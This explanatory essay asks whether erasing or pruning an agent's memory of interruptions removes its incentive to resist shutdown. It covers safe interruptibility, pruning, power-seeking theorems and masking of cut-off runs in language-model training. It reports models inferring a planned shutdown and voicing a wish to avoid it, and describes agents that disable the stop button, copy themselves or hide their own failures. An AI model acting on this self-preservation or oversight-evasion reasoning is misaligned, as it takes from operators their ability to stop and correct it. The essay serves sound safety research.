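# Erasing an AI agent's memory before shutdown: does it remove the incentive to resist, or only hide it?

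## Why would an agent resist shutdown, and how could erasing memory prevent it?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include the program controlling a warehouse robot and a language model that reads a company's email and runs commands on its computers. The people in charge of an agent sometimes have to stop it because it is doing harm or because they want to change it. The shutdown problem is how to design an agent that lets them. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Requiring competence makes the other requirements harder to meet, since a program too simple to interfere with its own switch is easy to turn off.

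Some proposals alter the agent's memory, on the theory that an agent with no record from which to expect a shutdown will do nothing to prevent one. In 2017, researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, announced a method of this kind for groups of learning machines. One of the researchers, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, explained in EPFL's *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?* that its "forgetting" mechanisms "essentially delete bits of a machine's memory", and compared them to the flash device in the film *Men in Black*. Here, memory erasure means removing a record of past events from anything that can influence the agent's later behaviour.

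In a shutdown, an operator ends the agent's run, either permanently or until a restart. In an interruption, the operator temporarily overrides the agent's actions and then lets it continue, as when a passenger takes control of a self-driving car to brake and then hands control back. Memory can affect what the agent does after an interruption, but not after a final shutdown, because the agent never runs again.

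### A reason to stay on, with no fear of death

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. If it plays no chess while it is off, then it should try to stop anyone from turning it off. The robot need not fear shutdown or value its own existence, because staying on helps it play chess. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point about fetching coffee, curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi. The argument works just as well without assuming that machines really want things. Thornley assumes only that the agent acts like it wants to achieve some goal and acts like it knows that people could shut it down.

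Researchers usually express an agent's goal in numbers, as rewards the agent receives after its actions or as a utility function, which scores whole courses of events. The expected value of an action is the average of the scores it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises expected value will favour staying on whenever the courses of events in which it keeps running score higher on average than those in which it is shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that this is the case "for almost any utility function". The higher average score, which depends on the agent's goal and its options, is the incentive to avoid shutdown.

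Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalised the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. A toy case shows how the proof works. An agent chooses one of five places, one of which is "off", and stays there for ever. Each place has a reward, and an agent that cares about the long run chooses the place with the highest. If "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the other four places makes the agent prefer that place and stay on. Each assignment of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has four counterparts that favour survival. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends this argument to trained agents. Under simplifying assumptions, with *n* places to swap, a share *n*/(*n*+1) of the goals compatible with the agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown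 in a new situation.

These theorems count goals but do not predict which goal a real agent will have, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers optimal agents and has yet to be extended to learned ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that self-preservation can serve one of these while harming another. To conclude that an agent will resist because staying on helps with one goal, one has to assume something about what else it cares about and how much. Conitzer discusses the clearest exception, an agent whose primary goal is to be off. We can therefore presume the incentive by default in agents that single-mindedly maximise something, but less strongly in other agents.

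### The robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard example of how an agent picks up this behaviour without anyone intending it. A robot can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. The rewards correctly reflect that the operators care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip.

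Leaving aside the walk out, which pays nothing, a trip outside is now worth

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

which is less than 0.6. The robot does better by staying in. The break-even point is a 40 per cent chance of rain; anything above that keeps it indoors.

A robot that learns by trial and error reaches the same result without doing this calculation. Suppose it keeps an estimate of the reward from each option, and after every trip moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it just received. Say the estimate for going outside starts at 1. One rainy trip lowers it to 0.9, a second to 0.81, and five in a row to about 0.59. With the usual mix of wet and dry days, the estimate takes longer to fall this far, about sixteen trips on average. Once it is below 0.6, the robot sorts boxes instead, which means a change in its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes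 and remembers.

Staying in is a mild form of anticipatory behaviour, which is anything an agent does because it expects a shutdown or an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also consider a worse form, in which the agent learns to disable the red button. If the robot in this example could do that, it would again earn a reward of 1 for each trip outside, 0.4 more than its best alternative.

In the example, a human switches the robot off, but the paper treats this as an interruption because the robot is soon working and learning again. According to the paper, the problem is that the robot treats the human's intervention as part of the task, when it should treat it as something external. The paper's remedy, safe interruptibility, is to have the agent learn in the long run to act as if it would never be interrupted again.

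### Three ways to come to expect a shutdown

The warehouse robot expects trouble outside because it has had trouble there before. Most of the formal work addresses this kind of learning from experience. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) write in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the challenge is to train an agent that does not learn to avoid deactivation, and that the kill switch itself is not a technical challenge. They add that when several agents learn side by side, each can learn from the others' interruptions as well as its own.

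An agent can also get its warning during the run itself, from a cue, which is an observation that makes the agent consider a coming shutdown more likely. Thorstad describes two such tests on language models. In one, Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. In the other, models working through a list of maths problems learned partway that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Neither test depended on an earlier shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong leave this case open. If the agent is shut down every night at two for an hour, or receives notice in advance, they think that "a completely different solution" may be necessary, partly because people would then want the agent to prepare for the shutdown.

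Finally, a language model can learn about shutdown from its training data, which includes a good deal of human writing about machines that people turn off. Thornley notes that language models already sometimes express a desire to avoid shutdown, reasoning that it would keep them from achieving their goals. By contrast, he says with some confidence that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is shutdownable, because it does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them if it did. Memory erasure is meant to make an agent similarly unaware of shutdown, even though the agent may well be able to interfere.

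The routes overlap. If the warehouse robot has a window, it can go out on dry days and sort boxes on wet ones, for an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, which is better than always doing one or the other. The operators might be quite content with that. However, the robot can treat rain as a sign of shutdown only if it has had wet trips before, just as a model can understand an email about a 5 p.m. shutdown only if it already knows what shutting down a computer system is.

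### Where the memory sits

An artificial agent's memory is spread over at least three places. The learning record is the stored experience from which a person or an automatic procedure trains the agent's behaviour. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, it is a sequence of entries, each holding the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and a processing step can alter the sequence before the agent learns from it. The working state is what a running agent carries from step to step or session to session, such as a language model's input text, summaries, notes, files and caches. The trained weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training has adjusted. They hold what the agent has learned, in a form that nobody can read directly. In the simple robot above, the two estimates serve as the weights.

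| What the operator erases | Expectation from past shutdowns | Expectation from a cue in the present run | Expectation from general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the learning record | Prevents it, if the entries go before training uses them | Leaves the cue in view; the agent may never learn what it signals | Little effect, unless all writing about shutdown goes too |
| Working state | Removes notes and summaries of earlier stops | Removes the cue itself | No effect |
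| Knowledge in the trained weights | Removes the learned lesson, if the method finds all of it | Leaves the cue in view, perhaps without its meaning | The one erasure aimed at it directly |

The condition in the first cell is easy to overlook. If the operator deletes the log of all five wet trips after the robot's estimate has reached 0.59, the robot's behavior doesn't change, because it chooses what to do using the estimate, which already reflects the rain. To have any effect, the operator must remove the entries before the update, reset the estimate, or retrain the robot from a cleaned record. For a language model, retraining can mean repeating a long and expensive training run, which explains the interest in unlearning, the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a given piece of information.

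A language-model agent whose weights never change can still carry a lesson from one session to the next if it writes "the operator stopped me when I touched the payment system" in a file and reads the file next session. The lesson is then stored in the agent's working state, rather than in a learning record as it is for the robot, so an operator who cleans up only the training data will miss it.

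### Erasing too late

Soares and colleagues reduce the shutdown problem to three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent observes their choice and acts again. All the dangerous moves against the button happen in the first step, when the agent can still make a press less likely by deceiving the programmers or blocking their access to the button. The agent makes these moves because of what it expects at that point, and wiping its memory after the press cannot change that earlier expectation.

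Suppose that at nine in the morning the model reads the emails about the 5 p.m. shutdown. If the operator shuts it down for good at five and then deletes the whole day from its memory, the deletion has no effect on anything the model did between nine and five, and there is no later behaviour for it to affect. A rule of always wiping the last hour before a final shutdown, announced or not, has no effect either, because the agent still has that hour's memories during the hour.

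Erasing the agent's memory of a past period can matter in a few circumstances. The agent may restart, in which case whatever survives in its files will shape the next run. It may keep learning, or its record may be used to train a successor, so that one shutdown affects behavior in later ones. Or the operator may erase the memory while the agent is still running. If the operator deletes the emails from its working state at noon, the agent spends the remaining five hours without the warning. But the deletion doesn't undo anything the agent did in the three hours before noon. If it copied itself to another server or disabled the switch, the copy still exists and the switch is still broken, whether or not the agent remembers what it did.

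### Incentive or information

Suppose the erasure works as intended. The operator removes every rainy trip from the record before the robot learns from it, so the robot's estimate for going outside stays at 1 and it goes out. It doesn't disable the red button because its estimates don't reflect the button's effect. But it still rains half the time and someone still runs out to fetch the robot, so the average reward for a trip is 0.5, and it would be 1 with the button disabled. A more capable robot could work this out from a weather log and one sentence about what the operators do when it rains.

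Other proposals change the agent's preferences rather than its knowledge. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they do not prefer a longer run to a shorter one. Such an agent could know everything about the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues argue for addressing the incentive itself, and warn against building "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". An agent with gaps in its memory may be similar to that system, with the same reason to resist but no idea that there is anything to resist. Alternatively, an agent that never expects a shutdown may have no such reason in any sense that affects its behavior.

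## What happens when interrupted episodes are deleted from the learning record?

An agent that learns by trial and error may go through thousands of episodes, each one a complete attempt at a task. In the simplest kind of memory erasure, the operator deletes every episode that contained an interruption, and the agent learns from the rest.

Deleting the rainy trips works for the warehouse robot, but only because the rain is unrelated to the boxes. A rainy trip would also have earned a reward of 1 if the human had stayed indoors, so the deleted trips were no worse than the others apart from the interruption. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents* with Laurent Orseau, warned in 2016 that deleting histories from an agent's training data can change its behaviour in unfortunate ways. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite a small example of this when explaining their own method.

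### How deletion can lead an agent towards interruption

An agent begins each episode by choosing between two actions, a and b. Action b leads to a reward of 1/2. Action a leads to a fork, where chance takes over: half the time the agent reaches an exit and a reward of 2/3, and half the time it lands in a ditch and gets nothing. The rewards arrive one step after the choice, so the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Without interruptions, the two actions are worth

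b: γ × ½ = γ/2

a: γ × (½ × ⅔ + ½ × 0) = γ/3

and the agent should choose b.

Now suppose that an operator interrupts the agent every time it lands in the ditch, then deletes the whole episode. After the agent has tried each action a hundred times, the record looks like this:

| Action | Episodes tried | Episodes left | True value | Value according to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 50 | γ/3 | 2γ/3 |
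| b | 100 | 100 | γ/2 | γ/2 |

All fifty surviving episodes with action a ended at the exit. In the record, the fork looks perfectly safe and a looks like the better action, so the agent switches to a. Its real average reward drops from 1/2 to 1/3. The operator now has to interrupt half of all episodes, but would never have had to interrupt an agent that chose b. More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because each new visit to the ditch disappears from the record too.

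This can happen even if the operator misses some visits. If a few ditch episodes survive, they lower the estimate for a, but with these numbers the agent still prefers a as long as the operator catches more than two thirds of the visits. If the operator catches half, the agent chooses b again but still overestimates the value of a as 4γ/9 instead of γ/3.

The erasure kept this agent from expecting an interruption, as it was meant to. The agent ends up in the ditch because it hasn't learned that the ditch exists, not because it is resisting anyone.

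### Deleting by outcome

The problem is that the operator chose which episodes to delete by how they turned out. The ditch is bad for the agent whether or not anyone interrupts it there, but deleting the interrupted episodes also removed the evidence of that. The same problem arises in any dataset where a result affects whether it is recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film site whose users rate only the films they enjoyed. Comedy and horror both get five-star ratings, so users appear to like them equally.

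Wang and colleagues study how to estimate the value of one policy from records of an agent that followed another, when some of the records break off early. They call the missing data ignorable if, given the current state, the action and the history so far, the chance that the next entry goes missing does not depend on the next state or reward. An analyst can then use the remaining entries, and with enough data the estimate will be right. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong however much data there is. In simulations with 500 recorded runs, the average error was about 0.03 when the gaps were ignorable and 0.60 when they depended on the reward. With 1,000 runs, the larger error was still 0.61, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only 82 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent with 500 runs, because they had narrowed around a wrong estimate.

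The error can go in either direction. Sepsis patients who leave intensive care early tend to be healthier, so dropping their unfinished hospital records makes treatment look worse than it is. When Wang and colleagues cut short some of 4,490 complete patient histories in this way, the estimated value of the doctors' usual treatment fell from 1.08 to 0.50.

Their remedy is to weight each surviving entry by the inverse of its chance of surviving. That brought the hospital estimate back up to 0.99. In the ditch example, if the operator catches nine visits out of ten, five of the fifty ditch episodes survive. Counting each of them ten times restores the fifty, and the value of a returns to γ/3. However, this method requires knowing the survival chances, and Wang and colleagues point out that the observed data alone cannot even show whether the gaps are ignorable. Operators can learn these chances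 more easily than a hospital can, because they can log how often they interrupt in each situation. But if they catch every visit, no ditch episodes survive, and weighting cannot restore them.

Another option is to keep the interrupted episodes and adjust for the interruptions. Armstrong analyses such a learner in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*. It weights each episode by how likely its actions would have been under the uninterrupted policy, relative to the policy the agent actually followed. The learner arrives at the right values if the chance of interruption stays below some fixed level less than 100%.

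The method can fail when operators want interruptions to become increasingly reliable. In Armstrong's counterexample, the uninterrupted policy chooses with equal probability between an action with reward −1 and one with reward −3, so the correct value is −2. In episode *n*, an interruption forces the −3 action with probability 1 − 1/(*n* log *n*). The −1 action becomes very rare but never stops occurring, and each time it occurs it carries a weight of *n* log *n*, enough to outweigh everything the learner has recorded before. In one version of the method the estimate keeps jumping back towards −1, and in the other it keeps dropping towards minus infinity. The method does work if the chance of escaping an interruption shrinks more slowly, for example as 1/log *n*.

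It also requires the interruptions within an episode to be independent of one another. If the operator interrupts at exactly one of two places in every episode, no episode passes through both without interruption, and weighting cannot correct for that.

### Pruning single steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a method called pruning, which deletes only the steps during which an interruption takes place and keeps the rest of the episode. They designed it for groups of agents that learn side by side, and their motivating example is two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking.

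Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars, with Adam's in front. Both cars earn rewards for speed and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, whereas Bob never intervenes. But when Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't brake, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore does better by tailgating, because the penalty is small and it avoids the slowdowns. When it later snows, Adam needs to brake but doesn't dare. The cars have learned to prevent interruptions while leaving his controls in full working order, and Bob's car learned its part entirely from interruptions to Adam's.

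Bob's car is an independent learner. It keeps a value for each of its own actions and treats everything else on the road, including Adam, as part of the environment. A joint action learner keeps a value for every combination of all the agents' actions, so it can trace a slowdown to Adam's braking. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners need no pruning, given enough exploration and a learning rule that doesn't depend on the interruptions. However, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million.

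For independent learners, their Theorem 3 shows that the same kind of learning rule is not enough. Two agents each choose heads or tails, and both earn 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. An interruption forces the first agent to play heads and the second to play tails. Suppose the second agent currently prefers tails but makes a random choice with probability ε, to keep exploring. If the first agent plays heads, it earns the reward only when the second agent escapes interruption, explores, and happens to pick heads. With θ as the probability that an interruption takes effect, the chance of this is

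(ε/2) × (1 − θ).

With ε at 0.2 and no interruptions, heads earns a reward one time in ten. If interruptions take effect nine times in ten, heads earns a reward one time in a hundred. The first agent can't see the second agent's choice or the interruption, so it learns only that heads now earns a reward less often.

Pruning requires a signal after every step that tells the agents whether any of them was interrupted. If one was, they all discard the step before updating their estimates. The first agent in the game then learns only from steps on which the second chose freely, and on those steps heads is rewarded one time in ten, however often the operator intervenes. In the driving example, both cars discard the steps on which Adam brakes, so Bob's car learns the penalty for tailgating but not its advantage. El Mhamdi's comparison of pruning to the flash device in *Men in Black* is loose, because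 the device removes memories that people already have, while pruning discards a step before it can influence the agent.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use Q-learning, which updates its estimates one step at a time. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Deleting a step removes one update and leaves the others intact, whereas a learner that adds up the rewards of a whole episode couldn't simply skip a step.

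The missing steps must also not distort what the agent learns about the world, and two lemmas deal with this. Write *x* for the current state, *a* for the joint action of all the agents, *y* for the next state and *r* for the reward, and let Θ be 1 if someone interrupts an agent on that step and 0 if nobody does. Lemma 2 states that

P(Θ | *y*, *r*, *x*, *a*) = P(Θ | *x*, *a*).

Once you know the state and what every agent did, seeing what happened next doesn't help you work out whether there was an interruption. Pruning therefore removes the same share of every outcome. If an action leads to one result 30 times in a hundred and to another 70 times, and pruning removes half of each, 15 and 35 remain, in the same proportion as before. Lemma 1 shows that, for a single agent that knows only its own action, the chances of each next state and reward in the pruned record do not depend on how often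 operators interrupt.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that pruning makes independent learners safely interruptible in a sense they define for groups: the agents keep trying every action in every state, and the interruption probability doesn't affect what they learn from any given update. The guarantee doesn't cover the behaviour they finally learn. Interruptions still change how often the agents visit each state, and if a group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may push it towards one of them. The proof also requires that interruptions sometimes fail, though less and less often. If operators always succeeded in interrupting an agent in a certain state, pruning would leave no record of what the agent can do there.

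### When the operator reacts to what happens

The ditch example violates the condition in Lemma 2 because, from the fork, the chance of a deletion is 0 if the next state is the exit and 1 if it is the ditch. Pruning solves the problem only if the interruption signal falls on the right step. If the operator interrupts once the agent is in the ditch, and the signal marks the step that starts there, the step from the fork to the ditch stays in the record and the agent learns about the danger. If the signal marks the step that ends in the ditch, pruning deletes that step and the fork looks safe again. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe this case, in which removing every step that leads into a state makes the state vanish from the world as the agent learns it.

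In their model, the operator's decision to interrupt can't depend on the result, because the operator presses the button or doesn't before the agent acts. The proof of Lemma 2 also assumes that the current state and the joint action completely determine the next state and reward, so there is no random variation for the operator to react to. Wang and colleagues note that missing data are always ignorable in this special case.

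People usually interrupt a machine because they see something going wrong, and the timing alone can break the condition. A single command from a language-model agent may run for several minutes. If it starts deleting the wrong files and someone stops it halfway, the bad result and the interruption belong to the same step, so pruning that step removes the evidence that the command was a bad idea.

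The condition can also fail because the operator knows more than the agent. Suppose a car's sensors can't distinguish black ice from dry road, but its passenger can. Thirty of a hundred corners are icy, and the passenger takes over on twenty-seven of them. Pruning removes those twenty-seven, leaving seventy dry corners and three icy ones. The car therefore learns that it skids on at most about 4 per cent of corners, although 30 per cent were icy. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the agents observe the full state of the environment.

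Interruptions satisfy the condition if they happen at random, as in a fire drill, or follow a fixed rule that uses only information the agent also has. But an emergency stop is almost always a response to signs that something has gone wrong, so pruning's guarantee is weakest for the interruptions people care about most.

In EPFL's announcement, Alexandre Maurer, another of the researchers, said that safe interruptibility works however complicated the system is, however many robots it includes and whatever the type of interruption. This claim is much broader than the theorem, which covers agents with finitely many states and actions, a full view of their surroundings and a reliable interruption signal. The lemmas also don't hold for every type of interruption. El Mhamdi was more careful in the same announcement. He said the system works really well when mistakes have minor consequences, but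 that safety ruled it out for running the driverless shuttle buses in the Swiss town of Sion without human supervision. He proposed training the program in a simulation of the town, then installing it in a vehicle and letting it explore very little.

The theorem also assumes that the agent stores its estimates in a table, where extra updates to one state do not directly alter the entries for others. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, and El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that it may fit too closely to the states into which interruptions push the agents. They suggest changing experience replay, in which the learner stores past steps and trains on samples of them, so that it more often samples steps taken long after the last interruption. They consider this "likely to solve this issue" but offer no proof or experiment.

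### Cut-off runs in the training of language models

Developers of language models now routinely discard attempts that were cut off early, for reasons unrelated to the shutdown problem. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task and a program scores each one, for example with 1 if the model's code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the above-average attempts and less likely to act as it did in the others. The system cuts off any attempt that exceeds a limit on length, steps or time, and many developers then mask that attempt, which means leaving it out of the update. These attempts are stopped by a limit rather than by an operator, and this work does not test whether models avoid shutdown, but it provides evidence on how discarding attempts changes what a model learns.

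Developers call this *overlong filtering*, and it has a reasonable motive. According to *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the term, giving every cut-off attempt a low score can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and masking those attempts made training more stable and improved the results. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the method to a coding agent, masking every run that reached the limit on text, steps or time (20 minutes). One reason was that an agent may find a correct fix without noticing and keep editing random files until the system stops it. If the tests pass, training without masking would reward the random edits along with the fix. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a set of training instructions for a coding agent, uses the filter with limits of 200 turns and one hour per run.

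*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) reports that runs exceeding the limit were often ones in which the agent had got stuck in a loop. If developers discard these runs, the agent is never penalised for looping and may loop more often as training goes on. The paper gives no figures for this effect, but a hypothetical example shows how it could arise. Suppose one approach to fixing bugs always finishes and succeeds half the time, while another succeeds a third of the time and otherwise loops until the cut-off. With the cut-off runs deleted, the second approach has a 100% success rate in the remaining data and the first has 50%, so the worse approach looks better.

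*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) measured the effect of masking cut-off answers in coding models. The larger the share of cut-off answers the researchers masked, the faster the models' answers grew and the closer to the length limit they settled, though masking 30 per cent made answers grow about as fast as masking all of them. Under complete masking, performance rose quickly and then fell. Like the agent that learned to choose a, these models moved towards the point where cut-offs happen. Together AI's agent also took more steps per run as training went on. Together AI counts this as a benefit because the agent spread its reasoning over more steps, but the same trend could come from never penalising a run for reaching the step limit.

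Masking can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which many good attempts ran into the length limit, and masking them discarded most of the data. The few attempts left for each task had nearly identical scores, so training had almost no differences to learn from and stalled. The usual measurements did not show the cause, and raising the limit fixed the problem.

The results depend on what a cut-off reveals about the run. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training a model on mathematics in stages, each allowing longer answers. Masking helped in earlier stages, but in the last, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model did better when cut-off answers were penalised. A plausible explanation is that a tight limit cuts off good and bad answers alike, which is close to the condition in Lemma 2, while an answer still unfinished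 after 32,000 tokens probably won't reach a correct solution. The evidence for tight limits is mixed, however. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) favours penalising cut-off answers because this made the model use tokens more efficiently and preserved its ability to improve later, but *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that this comparison covered only a first stage with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

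Penalties are a bigger problem for shutdown than for coding. Golubev and colleagues kept their long runs and subtracted a penalty that grew with every step past a threshold. At the maximum length, the penalty reached one point, as much as the agent earned for solving the task. This trains an agent to finish before the limit, which is what a developer wants from a coding agent. The same penalty attached to an operator's stop button would train the agent to avoid being stopped. Like the warehouse operators, the developers must choose between counting the interruption, which teaches the agent to avoid it, and discarding the run, which may teach the agent something false about its work.

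Pruning individual steps is harder here than in Q-learning, because this training method typically gives a whole attempt one score and applies it to every token. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows that masking part of an agent's run generally changes the objective being trained. Apart from a difference in token averaging, this bias disappears only if the masked part's contribution to the update is uncorrelated with how well the run did relative to the others. This condition closely resembles the one in Lemma 2, and a step where somebody intervened because the run was going badly is unlikely to meet it.

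Some developers try to discard only the interruptions that the agent did not cause. *iCoder-27B* (2026) retries after any error on a fixed list of system errors, and applies masking if there is still no verdict. All other failures count against the model. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) makes the same distinction. Before computing the group's average score, it drops runs that ended in a server fault, because a false failure would lower the average even if it were masked. If the agent caused the run to end, for instance by writing an infinite loop, the run counts as a failure.

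A random server crash is unrelated to how well a run was going, so dropping the run does no harm. But an agent that can run any code can also crash the server. If the system then blames the server, a failed run disappears and the agent looks more successful than it is. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges this problem and reports no known exact method for separating the two kinds of fault when the agent's code runs inside the environment's own processes. Separating them would rarely help when a human operator interrupts the run, since operators usually stop an agent because of what it was doing.

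## Can an agent learn as if interruptions never happened?

Deleting interrupted experience can leave an agent with a false picture of its work, because people tend to interrupt when something is going wrong. Two other methods aim for the same result as forgetting, but they don't delete anything. Orseau and Armstrong look for learners that end up behaving the same way whether or not anyone interrupts them, even though every interruption stays in the record. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) put the agent in a simulation during each interruption, so that its record shows it working and earning rewards the whole time.

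### Interruption as a forced action

The warehouse robot stays indoors because it learns to treat the rainy-day shutdowns as part of how the outdoors works. Orseau and Armstrong propose overriding the robot's choice of action while leaving its observations alone. When it rains, the operator sends a signal that makes the robot drive itself back in. The record then shows that the robot went out, turned round and came back, as if it had chosen to.

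Three things define an interruption in this scheme. A function *I* gives the situations in which operators want to interrupt, such as the edge of a cliff. An interruption policy gives the actions the agent must then take, such as stepping back or standing still. Finally, a number θ between 0 and 1 gives the chance that the command takes effect. If π is the agent's own policy, its actual behaviour is the mixture

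θ*I* × (interruption policy) + (1 − θ*I*) × π.

Orseau and Armstrong build θ into the agent as the chance that a press of the button works, not the chance that someone presses it. With θ at 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. They need these failures for the proof, as explained below.

Their definition of safe interruptibility starts with an agent that has a history full of interruptions and supposes that nobody ever interrupts it again. It compares the expected reward from the agent's own policy with the expected reward from the best possible policy in the same situation. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between the two shrinks to zero, whatever the operators choose for *I* and for the interruption policy, under some schedule in which θ rises to 1. A weaker version requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. The definition sets no deadline, so an agent can avoid interruptions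 for a long time and still satisfy it.

### Why the best earner fails the test

An example from the paper shows that an agent can fail this definition by being too good at its task. The agent moves between two states, s1 and s2. In s1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a gives a reward of 1 and takes it to s2. In s2, action a again gives a reward of 1, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's.

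Without interruptions, the agent should always choose a, for a total of

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Now suppose that interruptions take effect in s2 at least half the time. An agent that keeps choosing a gets 1 for its first step and on average at most ½ for its second. Even if it got the full reward on every step after that, its total would be

1 + ½ × ½ + (¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1.75,

and further interruptions push the real figure below this. An agent that always chooses b stays in s1, where nobody interrupts it, and earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

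So an agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will avoid s2. It stays 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum forever, so it isn't safely interruptible. The operators want an agent that keeps choosing a, even though doing so leads to interruptions and earns it less reward than it could get.

### Two update rules

Sarsa is a standard learning method that differs from Q-learning in a single term. After each step, both move Q(s, a), their estimate for taking action a in state s, a fraction α of the way towards a target:

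Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [*r* + γ max Q(s′, ·)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [*r* + γ Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action available in s′, while Sarsa's uses the value of a′, the action the agent actually takes there. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, because it learns the value of the best behaviour while the agent follows a different one. Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of whatever the agent does, including what an operator makes it do.

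Suppose that both learners know the correct values for the two-state example before any interruptions start. Each state is worth 2. In s1, action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9. In s2, the action b that an interruption would force is worth 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. Then the operator begins to interrupt. The agent moves from s1 to s2, has to take b there, and updates its estimate for the move it made in s1:

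Q-learning's target: 1 + ½ × 2 = 2

Sarsa's target: 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

Q-learning's estimate stays at 2 no matter how often this happens. If the operator interrupts half of the visits, Sarsa's targets average 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 for staying put, so the Sarsa agent starts to avoid s2.

Both learners keep all their data and correctly record that b gives no reward in s2. But the Q-learning agent records this under b, an action it would not choose, so the bad result never lowers the value it assigns to going to s2. The same happens with the warehouse robot once the operator makes it drive itself home. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values a trip outside at 1, the higher of the values for carrying a box (1) and turning back (0). Sarsa averages the two over wet and dry days and gets 0.5, so it keeps the robot indoors sorting boxes for 0.6.

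Orseau and Armstrong prove that ordinary Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, is not safely interruptible, but that a small change makes it so. Their version, Safe Sarsa, computes the learning target using a new action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the action the agent actually took.

### Why the button has to fail sometimes

The proof for Q-learning relies on an older theorem, which shows that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values however the agent behaves, provided it tries every action in every state infinitely often. As with pruning, an override that always worked in some state would break this condition.

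To try a particular action in such a state, the agent has to escape the interruption and then pick that action. If it explores by acting at random with probability ε and has *m* actions to choose from, the chance of this is at least

(1/*m*) × ε × (1 − θ).

Orseau and Armstrong let both ε and 1 − θ shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to the state, so their product shrinks as 1/*n*. Since the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent keeps trying every action forever. If 1 − θ shrank as 1/*n* instead, the product would shrink as 1/*n*^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the agent would eventually stop trying some actions.

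With the simplest constants, one press in ten still fails after a hundred visits to a state, and one in a hundred after ten thousand. The paper also gives a schedule that depends only on the time *t*, with θ = 1 − *c*′/log *t*. If *c*′ is 1, about 7 per cent of presses still fail after a million steps. Operators can choose a much smaller constant, but then the agent rarely tries its own actions in the states where they interrupt it, so it learns more slowly. This is awkward for an emergency stop, because the guarantee depends on the agent sometimes carrying on in dangerous states.

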